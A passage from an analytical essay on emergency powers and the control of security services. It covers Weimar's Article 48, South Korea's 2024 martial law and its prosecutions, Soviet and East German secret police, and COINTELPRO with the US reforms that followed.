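The third paragraph required the president to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, of every measure without delay, and to revoke any that a simple majority of the Reichstag demanded he revoke. The fourth let a state government take similar temporary measures when delay was dangerous, but the president or the Reichstag could make it revoke them.

The fifth paragraph of Article 48 left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed. The interior ministry drafted one in 1926, but President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, objected to the limits it would put on him.

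Unlike a Roman dictator, the German president under Article 48 could declare his own emergency and decide how long it would last, unless the Reichstag stopped him.

### How dissolution defeated the Reichstag's veto

Under Article 25, the president could dissolve the Reichstag, though "only once for the same reason", and an election had to follow within sixty days. The drafters meant this to let voters settle a conflict between president and parliament, but it also let the president get rid of the only body that could revoke his decrees.

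Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning chancellor in March 1930, after a majority coalition had collapsed over unemployment insurance. Brüning had no majority. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930*, the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 on 16 July to reject his plan to cover the budget deficit, and the government enacted a modified version by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day.

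The annulment took legal effect and the decree lapsed. But there was now no Reichstag to annul another one, and on 26 July Hindenburg issued a revised version. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The new Reichstag did not meet until October.

German History in Documents and Images describes Brüning as using Article 48 both to enact his taxes and to dissolve the Reichstag, but the power to dissolve it came from Article 25. He needed both articles, because the decree would have stayed annulled without the dissolution, and Article 25 alone would have let him call an election but not collect his new taxes in the meantime.

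The rule against dissolving the Reichstag twice for the same reason did little to restrain the president, because he could always give a new reason. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved it, openly giving as his reason that it might demand the repeal of his latest decree. The deputies still voted against the government by 512 to 42, but the government treated the vote as void because the chancellor had already put the dissolution order on the speaker's table.

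Between those two dissolutions, the threat of another was usually enough to keep the Reichstag from repealing emergency decrees. The Reichstag's index of its proceedings, which the Bavarian State Library has put online (Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*), records repeated motions by Communists, Nazis and Nationalists to repeal Brüning's decrees. They failed by 292 votes to 254, 334 to 233 and 302 to 246. The Social Democrats, who had moved the successful annulment in July 1930, now helped keep the decrees in force because they expected another election to bring in more Nazis.

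Historians usually count 98 statutes and 5 emergency decrees in 1930, 34 statutes and 44 decrees in 1931, and 5 statutes and 66 decrees in 1932. Other totals circulate, including the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's figure of 60 decrees for 1932. The index supports the usual figures for the first two years. It lists 3 decrees for 1930, probably fewer than the usual 5 because it leaves out the measures that the Reichstag annulled in July. It lists 42 for 1931, two of which only repeal older decrees. It stops at 12 May 1932, with 20 decrees for that year, so it can't be used to choose between 60 and 66. With either total, decrees outnumbered statutes by at least twelve to one in 1932.

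Many of these decrees dealt with bank holidays, a fee for travelling abroad, the screening of foreign films and the tax on brandy, subjects that had little to do with public order in the ordinary sense.

### The removal of Prussia's government

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people and its largest police force. A coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun had governed it for most of the 1920s. Braun lost his majority in April 1932 but stayed on as caretaker because no other coalition could form.

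On 20 July 1932 the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an Article 48 decree to dismiss Braun's ministers and put himself in charge of Prussia as national commissioner. He blamed them for failing to keep order, citing a street battle at Altona three days earlier in which eighteen people had died. Hindenburg had signed the decree before the battle and left the date blank.

A general took over executive power in Berlin, and soldiers briefly arrested the heads of its police. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, yielded after saying he would do so only to force. In 1923 he had supported using Article 48 against the left-wing governments of Saxony and Thuringia, though Stibbe reports that he later admitted to sleepless nights over it. He and his party now decided against armed resistance or a general strike. The army was stronger than the police, and with some six million people out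 of work, strikers would have been easy to replace.

They went to court instead. On 25 October the constitutional court in Leipzig ruled that Prussia had not failed in its legal duties, so Papen could not rely on the first paragraph of Article 48. However, it held that the second paragraph allowed a commissioner to take over the ministries temporarily to restore order. Braun's ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament, but Papen kept control of the police.

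When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the police. The Nazis gained this control through a lawful appointment, six months after Papen had taken it from a government committed to the republic. In February Göring told policemen to use their guns freely against enemies of the state and enrolled about 50,000 men from the Nazi stormtroopers and other right-wing groups as auxiliaries.

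### The decrees of 1933

The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February 1933. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights named in Article 48 "until further notice". The decree also allowed the national government to take over any state that failed to restore order, and by mid-March the government had used this power across the rest of Germany. Detainees had no right to a hearing before a judge. The Reichstag never demanded the decree's repeal, and the political police used it to imprison people without trial until 1945.

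The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that Hitler relied on the precedent of Article 48 to pass the Enabling Act of 23 March. Legally, the Act was a constitutional amendment, so two-thirds of the Reichstag's members had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. It let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. Article 48 helped indirectly, because the police used the February decree issued under it to arrest opposition deputies.

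The Act passed by 444 votes to 94. All 81 Communists were absent, in custody or in hiding, as were 26 of the 120 Social Democrats. If all 647 members of the Reichstag had attended, the Act would have needed 432 votes, so the same 444 votes would still have been enough. But stormtroopers filled the corridors, and no one can know how the centre parties would have voted without them there.

The Enabling Act was due to lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government took over. The Reichstag, by then made up of Nazis and deputies who sat as the party's guests, renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

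### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

Defenders of Article 48 point to 1923, when the republic survived hyperinflation, a French occupation of the Ruhr, Communist risings and Hitler's attempted coup. President Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, used it freely. Stibbe counts fifty uses of the article or its predecessor in 1919 and seventy more between 1920 and 1923. In September 1923 Ebert declared a nationwide military emergency, and in November he gave executive power to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Ebert ended the emergency in February 1924 at Seeckt's request.

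The republic was lucky that Seeckt gave the power back, given the army's record in those months. Troops removed the elected governments of Saxony and Thuringia, which included Communists, but left alone a right-wing government in Bavaria that was openly defying Berlin. The Social Democrats quit the national cabinet in protest. Seeckt had twice told Severing that his soldiers would not fire on other soldiers if part of the army backed a right-wing coup.

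The Reichstag also granted emergency powers itself in 1923, passing two enabling acts, each by a two-thirds majority, that let the cabinet deal with the economic crisis by decree. The October act was to end by 31 March 1924, or sooner if the parties in government changed. It lapsed after three weeks, when the Social Democrats left the government. The December act ran until 15 February 1924 and required ministers to consult a committee of fifteen deputies before issuing a decree. The Reichstag could repeal either act at any time. Ministers issued 45 decrees under the first and 68 under the second, including one that "temporarily" overturned the eight-hour working day and was not reversed after the act expired.

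Stibbe argues that a temporary grant of power from parliament can strengthen parliamentary government. He sees more danger in an emergency that the executive can declare alone and then protect by dissolving the legislature.

On the other reading, the article failed after 1930 because too few Germans wanted to keep the republic. In July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won 319 of 608 seats, so the republic's supporters could not form a majority, and no emergency clause could give them one. Ebert used the article to protect the constitution, while Hindenburg and the men around him hoped to replace parliamentary government with something more authoritarian.

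This explains 1932 better than 1930. The Reichstag that annulled Brüning's decree had only 12 Nazi deputies and did not have to face the voters until 1932. If eight deputies had changed sides on 18 July, the decree would have survived. Brüning could have sought their votes by offering the Social Democrats better terms, but he did not need to, because he could dissolve the Reichstag and rule by decree. Article 48 made it easy to avoid a compromise while one was still possible, and the election that followed destroyed the majority that any later compromise would have needed. A deal might only have postponed the collapse, since unemployment kept rising for two more years.

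### Redesigning emergency powers

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, separated the powers that Hindenburg had combined. The presidency became largely ceremonial. The Bundestag, the new parliament, can remove a chancellor only by electing a replacement, so parties that agree only on opposing the chancellor cannot bring down the government and leave someone to rule by decree.

West Germany added detailed emergency rules to its constitution in 1968. A state of defence requires an armed attack on the country or an imminent threat of one. It also requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of all its members, and the consent of the upper house. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a standing committee drawn from both houses acts for it. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during the emergency, the constitutional court must be able to keep working, and the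 committee may not amend the constitution. The two houses can end the state of defence at any time by simple majorities. Germany has never declared one, so these rules remain untested.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more general design in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001. The executive could act alone for about a week while the legislature met. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two months, but each renewal would need a larger share of the votes. In a chamber of 300, counting all members whether or not they turn up, the scheme works like this:

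| Period | Share needed | Votes to continue | Members who can end it by not voting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Majority | 151 | 150 |
| Next two months | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Next two months | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 240 | 61 |

A government with 170 seats could start an emergency on its own. To extend it after two months, the government would need 10 votes from other parties, then 40, then 70. The opposition could demand evidence and concessions, and if a real emergency lasted long, the government would have to persuade most of them. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committee that oversees the government's conduct.

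None of the votes that kept Brüning's decrees in force reached 60 per cent. The Enabling Act of 1933 won 83 per cent of the votes cast, enough for Ackerman's highest step, but only 69 per cent of the full membership. Arresting opponents would help a government reach a threshold based on votes cast, but not one based on the full membership.

Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to the scheme in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), partly because they doubted that emergencies can be clearly separated from normal times. A government could also declare a new emergency when the old one lapsed, or use an ordinary majority to make its emergency powers permanent law, as legislatures often do after terrorist attacks. And 61 members could end an emergency that everyone else thought necessary, perhaps to win an unrelated concession. South Africa adopted a milder version in 1996. Its parliament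 must approve any emergency that lasts more than twenty-one days. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of members.

### Evidence from many countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, compares years with and without a state of emergency in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 4 per cent chance of declining in an ordinary year, for example, would have a 7 per cent chance in an emergency.

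Most emergencies are therefore not followed by democratic decline, and when decline does follow, the emergency may not have caused it. A war or an insurgency can weaken a democracy and also give its government a reason to declare an emergency. A leader who already intends to dismantle the constitution may declare one as a convenient way to do so. The result shows that emergencies are a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence that forbidding them would have saved the democracies that declined.

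About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored these provisions on questions such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, and whether the executive may then dissolve parliament or censor the press. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a natural disaster of a given severity. They also found greater harm to basic human rights where emergencies were easier to declare.

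Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Another possibility is that badly governed countries tend to have both generous emergency clauses and unsafe houses. Either way, the finding weakens the usual defence of broad powers, that they restrict some liberties but make people safer.

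### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's 1987 constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. He must first put the matter to his cabinet and must notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members demands an end to martial law, he must lift it. Unlike Hindenburg, he has no power to dissolve the Assembly.

An earlier constitution had contained a similar right, but it failed in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan's troops closed the Assembly building before members could hold a planned meeting to demand an end to martial law. Soldiers then killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju.

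President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His party held only 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and he accused the opposition of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. His martial law commander banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, although martial law gives the president no authority over the legislature.

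The opposition needed 151 members in the chamber. Police closed the compound's gates, reopened them to members for about half an hour, then closed them again. Some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Lee Jae Myung, the opposition leader, broadcast his climb and asked citizens to come. Thousands came, and some stood in front of military vehicles.

Special forces came by helicopter shortly before midnight. Air controllers in the capital had delayed them for about forty minutes because no one had given a reason for the flight. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers. The troops scuffled with people but did not fire, and they never reached the chamber.

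Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied giving such an order.

At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards. The constitution sets no deadline for the president to comply, and Yoon waited until nearly 4.30 a.m. to announce that he would.

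The resolution passed with 39 more votes than it needed. If soldiers had kept 40 more members out, the Assembly could not have passed a valid resolution, however many people were outside. Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency lapses if too few members vote to continue it, so a president gains nothing by keeping members out. The Korean rule instead requires members to reach the chamber and vote to end the emergency. In July 2025 the Assembly tried to fix this weakness by barring soldiers and police from entering its grounds during martial law unless the speaker gives permission.

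The vote at 1 a.m. also gave soldiers a clear reason to stop. An officer who held back before then was disobeying the president on his own judgement, but afterwards he could cite a public decision that the constitution required the president to accept.

### Removing Yoon

Impeaching a president takes 200 votes. Most of Yoon's party boycotted an attempt on 7 December, but a second passed on 14 December with 204. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him, which requires six judges to agree. Three of its nine seats were vacant, so a single dissent would have kept him in office.

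As acting president, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo did not appoint the three Constitutional Court judges the Assembly had nominated. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two of the judges. In November 2026 a court sentenced Han to three years in prison, finding that he had left the seats empty to impede President Yoon's impeachment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-prime minister gets three years for failing to appoint Constitutional Court judges*.

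On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. They found that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires, that he had not followed the proper procedure, and that he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from exercising its right to end martial law. They credited the quick end of martial law to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

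The cabinet, whose advice Yoon could ignore, had not restrained him as a binding vote later did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he called eleven members to his office shortly before his broadcast, and several have testified that he simply told them of his decision. He failed to summon nine others or told them too late.

### The criminal cases

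A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He says declaring martial law was a legitimate use of his authority. Prosecutors are asking the appeal court for the death penalty, and its verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997.

Yoon's only final sentence is the seven-year term that the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026. It covers the missing cabinet deliberations, a false martial law document and his use of the Presidential Security Service to resist arrest in January 2025. His guards had practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire to keep out investigators who had a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was not legitimate security work, as The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* reports.

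Another case concerns drones that South Korea's military sent over the North in 2024. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court found that Yoon had approved the flights to provoke North Korea and create the conditions for martial law. It cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 because it read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the trial court had, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers say the drones were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that the North had sent south. If the court is right, a strict definition of an emergency may lead a president who cannot find a qualifying crisis to try to start one.

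A court sentenced five commanders to between nine and eighteen years in prison in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that the court found them guilty of sending troops to the Assembly and the election commission and of organising teams to arrest politicians. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, received the longest term, and Kwak received the shortest. The former national police chief received twelve years, and the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received thirty. All of these cases are under appeal.

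By December 2026 prosecutors had indicted 75 people, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Fifteen of the 56 had been acquitted at their first trials. The accused now include Colonel Cho, who said he had held back the reinforcements, and Hong Jang-won, a former deputy intelligence chief who testified at the impeachment trial that Yoon had ordered him to help round up politicians. Their trials have barely begun, and prosecutors may have evidence against them that the public has not seen. But if courts convict officers who obstructed a coup from inside, the next officer in that position will have less reason to do the same.

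The Supreme Court gave its first ruling on an insurrection charge on 19 November 2026, in the case of Han, the former prime minister. It had no doubt that the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional. But it held unanimously that a defendant must at least have been willing to accept the undermining of the constitutional order to be guilty of insurrection, and that knowing an act might have this result is not enough. This requirement protects subordinates who did not understand what they were part of, but it also makes insurrection harder to prove against people who understood.

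The judges split over how to apply the test to Han, who had proposed a cabinet meeting before the broadcast. The majority found that the proposal did not prove he meant to help, because a meeting could not have constrained Yoon. Three dissenters said that Han knew the declaration was illegal and did nothing except secure a quorum for it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The court sent his fifteen-year sentence back to the appeal court, which left no insurrection conviction final two years after the declaration.

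The ruling party, which now controls the presidency and the Assembly, responded by seeking to impeach the chief justice. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Two years after martial law* calls this a new threat to the constitutional order, and some judges have warned that impeachment would undermine their independence.

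## Internal security services since 1917

An internal security service looks for spies, plotters and rebels inside its own country. It does most of its work in secret, unlike the soldiers South Koreans could watch on live television as they broke into parliament, and this makes it harder to control than a palace guard or an army. The service helps to define the threat, gathers the evidence and keeps the files, so its controller has to judge it largely on what its own officers report. The controller can't easily tell whether a report of few plots means that the country is safe or that the officers are idle, or whether a report of many means that the danger is real or that the officers invented it.

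Files are also a source of power. An officer who reads other people's letters may learn which ministers have something to hide, or which want to dismiss his chief.

### The Cheka's temporary mandate

The Bolshevik government created the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, on 20 December 1917, six weeks after seizing power. The name abbreviates the Russian for "Extraordinary Commission", and the founders presented the Cheka as temporary. Led by Felix Dzerzhinsky, it was supposed to carry out preliminary investigations and pass suspects to revolutionary tribunals. It could confiscate property, withdraw ration cards and publish lists of enemies, but it had no power to execute anyone.

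These limits lasted about two months. In February 1918, as the German army advanced, the government called for enemy agents and speculators to be shot on the spot, and the Cheka announced that it would carry out the executions. After an attempt on Lenin's life that August, it killed thousands of hostages and prisoners in the Red Terror. Martin Latsis, one of its leaders, reported 12,733 executions for 1918 to 1920. Historians generally think the real number was several times higher, and some put it above 100,000, but their main evidence is still the Cheka's own incomplete records.

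In February 1922, after winning the civil war, the government abolished the Cheka, an "extraordinary commission" with no fixed end date. A new body, the GPU, took over its work and was meant to send cases to the courts. Dzerzhinsky and most of his officers moved to the GPU, and by October the government had again allowed them to shoot some prisoners without trial. After further reorganisations, the service became part of the NKVD, the interior ministry, in 1934 and became the KGB in 1954.

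### The quotas of 1937 and 1938

In July 1937 Stalin asked regional party leaders how many former rich peasants and criminals in their areas should be shot or exiled. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, turned the replies into Order 00447, which gave each region one quota for executions and another for sentences of eight to ten years in a camp. The original quotas covered more than 250,000 people, of whom more than 70,000 were to be executed. In each region a panel of three, usually the local NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, sentenced the accused in their absence.

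The order set a limit of four months, but the operation lasted until November 1938. Regional chiefs could exceed their quotas only with Moscow's permission, and many asked for it. When the NKVD chief in Omsk asked to raise his execution limit to 8,000, Stalin wrote his agreement on the telegram. The panels sentenced about 767,000 people under this order and had about 387,000 of them shot. Separate operations against Poles, Germans and other minorities killed many more.

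In 1953 the interior ministry compiled for the Soviet leadership a yearly tally of death sentences in political cases. It lists 1,118 in 1936, 681,692 in 1937 and 1938 together, and 2,552 in 1939. It also records about 1.58 million arrests for the two peak years. It does not include people who died under interrogation.

The terror's sudden rise and fall are strong evidence that the NKVD was obeying orders, since a service running out of control would probably not have stopped within weeks of being told to. In the terms used for other forces, this was misuse by the controller, Stalin, on an enormous scale. Historians disagree about his reasons. Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin wanted to destroy a potential fifth column before a war, while J. Arch Getty gives more weight to pressure from regional party leaders who feared their local enemies.

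The quotas also destroyed any value the NKVD's reports had. An officer who had to find a fixed number of enemies by a fixed date had reason to ignore evidence that a suspect was innocent. The party leadership had authorised torture, and officers arrested the people whom tortured prisoners named. Each round of confessions seemed to confirm that the conspiracy was as large as Stalin feared.

Stalin controlled the NKVD partly by destroying its leaders. He dismissed Genrikh Yagoda in 1936 and had him shot in 1938. On 17 November 1938 he ended the mass operations with a decree that blamed the NKVD for them, and Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, lost his post a week later. Lavrentiy Beria, who replaced Yezhov, had him arrested the following April, and he was shot in February 1940. The NKVD also arrested thousands of its own officers. These purges protected Stalin from his police until he died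 in 1953, but they protected no one else, because each new chief could best prove his loyalty by finding enemies the last one had missed.

### How Beria fell

After Stalin's death in March 1953, Beria took charge of a ministry that combined the ordinary police, the secret police and their troops. His men guarded the Kremlin and protected the other Soviet leaders, so the leaders could not safely use the telephone to discuss removing him. He was also releasing prisoners and abandoning some of Stalin's last persecutions, so the case against him had more to do with the threat he posed to his colleagues than with cruelty.

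Nikita Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov, two of those colleagues, turned to the army. On 26 June 1953 the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, got armed officers into the Kremlin in official cars that the guards did not search. The officers waited outside a meeting of the party's ruling body, the Presidium, until Malenkov gave a signal. Then Marshal Georgy Zhukov, General Kirill Moskalenko and others came in and arrested Beria. They held him until dark, took him out past his own guards, and put him in a military prison. By then, army tanks had moved into Moscow.

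Most of the story of Beria's arrest comes from Khrushchev, Zhukov and Moskalenko, who had reasons to exaggerate their own parts and disagree on details but agree on the essentials. The plotters succeeded because they had an armed force outside Beria's command and he had no warning. The same was true when Tiberius used the night watch against Sejanus.

A special court under another marshal, Ivan Konev, tried Beria in secret and had him shot that December. Some of the charges, such as spying for Britain, were false, as were charges he had brought against others. Khrushchev then depended on the army, and in 1957 Zhukov helped him defeat rivals in the Presidium. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, whom he now considered too powerful.

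The KGB, created in 1954, lacked its predecessors' power to sentence people and answered to the party leadership collectively. It never killed on the scale that they had in the 1930s. But this arrangement protected the leadership as a group better than it protected any one leader. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, was part of the plot, and he met Khrushchev at the airport with guards he had chosen himself.

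### The KGB in August 1991

By 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening the central government's hold on the Soviet republics. In June Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's chairman, told a closed session of the Soviet parliament that the CIA had been recruiting "agents of influence" inside the country. His evidence was a 1977 KGB memorandum, which the deputies had no way to check. At the end of July Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, privately discussed replacing Kryuchkov and others. Yeltsin later concluded that the KGB had recorded the conversation.

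On 18 August 1991, two days before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the republics more power, a delegation visited him at his holiday house in Crimea. It included Yuri Plekhanov, who ran the KGB department that supplied his bodyguards. The KGB had cut his telephone lines and his link to the nuclear briefcase. When Gorbachev refused to hand over power, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, the ministers of defence and the interior, and five other officials announced that he was ill and that they now governed as an emergency committee.

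On paper, the committee controlled almost every armed body in the country. Alpha, a KGB commando unit, surrounded Yeltsin's country house on the morning of 19 August, but no order came to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where tens of thousands of people gathered to defend him. Kryuchkov then planned an assault on the building for the night of 20 August, to be led by Alpha.

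In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit saw the crowd outside the Russian parliament building and refused to attack. They could probably have taken the building, but only by killing large numbers of civilians. That January the unit had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, where fourteen people died, and leaders in Moscow had denied responsibility, so the officers had reason to expect that they would take the blame again. Several army commanders were also wavering or secretly in touch with Yeltsin. Three young men died that night when armoured vehicles met a barricade nearby, and the defence minister ordered his troops out of Moscow the next morning.

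Accounts differ over which officer in Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, first refused to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991, since many later wanted the credit. The refusal is weak evidence that the KGB had learned restraint, because the same unit had obeyed orders in Vilnius seven months earlier. Yeltsin's presence gave the officers an elected leader to obey instead, and the coup committee's hesitation suggested it might lose. The new leadership split the KGB into several agencies within months.

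### The Stasi and its files

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers, in a country of 16 million. From the 1970s its officers often preferred *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", to arrest. They spread rumours about a dissident, ruined his career or made his friends suspect him of informing. The victim usually could not prove that anyone was doing it.

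The Stasi's reports did not save the East German regime. They described public anger fairly accurately, but Erich Honecker, the party leader, later said he had paid them little attention because he could find the same things in the Western press. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Local officials had forces ready but held them back, and no clear order to fire came from Berlin.

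After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, people noticed smoke above Stasi buildings and guessed that officers were burning files. On 4 December, women in Erfurt led the first occupation of a district office. Citizens in other towns did the same, sealing archives and posting guards, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd entered the headquarters in Berlin. By then officers had torn up enough paper to fill about 16,000 bags. The foreign intelligence branch also got permission to destroy most of its records, so the surviving archive contains much less about spying abroad.

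The occupiers wanted to preserve the Stasi's files, some of which had already been burned. In September 1990, activists occupied the headquarters again because they feared a united Germany might lock the files away. A 1991 law let people read what the Stasi had collected about them, including the real names of informers. The law ended the Stasi's exclusive control of this evidence, but only after the state it protected had collapsed.

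### Why fearful rulers build more violent services

Greitens argues that rival, narrowly recruited services kill more people than a single, broadly recruited one, and that a ruler's choice between the two designs depends on what he fears most when he takes power. Rival services protect him better against a coup, while a single service protects him better against a discontented population. He cannot fully have both protections, and Greitens calls the choice between them the coercive dilemma.

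She measures fragmentation by how many services have overlapping duties and whether any body coordinates them. She measures exclusivity by how the officers' ethnic, regional or political background differs from that of the population. She then compares these measures with records of killings and detention. Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, with shorter studies of Chile, East Germany and Iraq.

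Taiwan allows a comparison of two security service designs under the same dictatorship. Chiang Kai-shek arrived from mainland China in 1949 with rival intelligence agencies, staffed by mainlanders who knew little about the Taiwanese. These agencies executed large numbers of people in the early 1950s. His son, Chiang Ching-kuo, brought them under central control and recruited more local people. Killings fell and surveillance improved. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos did the opposite. He put trusted men from his home region into key posts and let separate services compete for his favour, and killings rose during the later years of his rule.

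Both cases fit her point about poor intelligence, since rival agencies hide information from one another and outsiders cannot tell dissidents from their neighbours. Comparing one country before and after a change gives stronger evidence than comparing Taiwan with Iraq, because it holds much of the history constant. But the threats a regime faces change over time. Taiwan's rulers had crushed most organised opposition by the mid-1950s, so they would probably have killed fewer people even without the change.

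The NKVD is a difficult case for Greitens's theory. This single, centralised service shot more people in two years than most fragmented services ever have. Greitens might reply that her argument concerns how officers use violence when they have some discretion, whereas in 1937 Stalin told them how many people to kill. Central control made that order easier to carry out. A unified service may kill fewer people in most years and still be capable of killing far more if whoever controls it orders it to.

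### COINTELPRO

The best documented case of a democracy's security service turning on its citizens is COINTELPRO, a series of secret programmes that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran between 1956 and 1971 to disrupt domestic political groups. The targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War.

A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976 and published many of the FBI's documents. It found that headquarters had received 3,247 proposals for COINTELPRO actions and that agents had carried out 2,370 of them. The FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at headquarters alone and a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

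In an August 1967 memorandum, the FBI told its field offices to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" black nationalist groups. Agents wrote anonymous letters to spouses and employers and had informers spread rumours, much as Stasi officers did. In Chicago they sent the leader of a street gang a letter claiming that the Black Panthers had ordered his murder, hoping he would retaliate. In November 1964 the FBI posted Martin Luther King a recording made by hidden microphones, with a letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself.

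William Sullivan, who ran domestic intelligence at the FBI for most of the 1960s, told the committee that people there had asked whether these actions would work, but that he had never heard anyone ask whether they were legal or moral.

Two forms of capture overlapped at the FBI: misuse by its controllers and something closer to extraction by its director. Presidents of both parties used the bureau to collect information on critics and rivals, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap on Martin Luther King Jr. But J. Edgar Hoover, the director since 1924, told attorneys general little about COINTELPRO, and only in vague terms. His files on politicians made presidents reluctant to dismiss him, and he kept his job until he died in 1972.

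Activists and a journalist, rather than any official overseer, exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed stolen documents to newspapers. One document carried the unexplained heading "COINTELPRO". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programmes the next month. Carl Stern, a television reporter, later sued for the records that explained the term.

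### The reforms and how they have held

Congress made three lasting changes after these scandals. In 1976 it limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House created one in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required the government to get approval for wiretaps in national security cases from a new secret court, whose judges normally hear only from the government.

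The ten-year term limit has prevented another Hoover, though Congress suspended it once, in 2011, so that Robert Mueller could stay for twelve years. Mueller is also the only director appointed under the rule who has completed a term. The law sets only a maximum, and presidents can dismiss a director at any time, as Bill Clinton did in 1993 and Donald Trump did in 2017. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, more than two years early, after Trump had chosen Kash Patel to replace him. The reform guards against a director who grows too strong for presidents, but it does little to stop a president from replacing a director with a more obedient one.

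Between 1979 and 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received about 34,000 applications and refused eleven. Its defenders point out that judges often made the government change applications before approving them, which the totals don't show. In June 2013, however, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that since 2006 the court had been secretly ordering telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all calls in the United States. The judges had accepted that records of every American's calls could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. An appeals court later rejected that interpretation and ruled the collection unlawful.

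Members of the intelligence committees had known about the NSA's bulk collection of call records but could not discuss it in public. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but could not say so. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after the public learned of it.

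While Senate Intelligence Committee staff were investigating the CIA's torture of prisoners, CIA officers searched computers the staff were using. The agency's director, John Brennan, first denied it, then apologised in July 2014 after the CIA's inspector general had confirmed it.

Because of these reforms, the government now generally needs a judge's order to tap an American's telephone for intelligence purposes, and nobody has since found another program like COINTELPRO. But disclosure again came from someone breaking the law, as in 1971, so the absence of newer discoveries is not very reassuring.

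### Section 702 after its expiry

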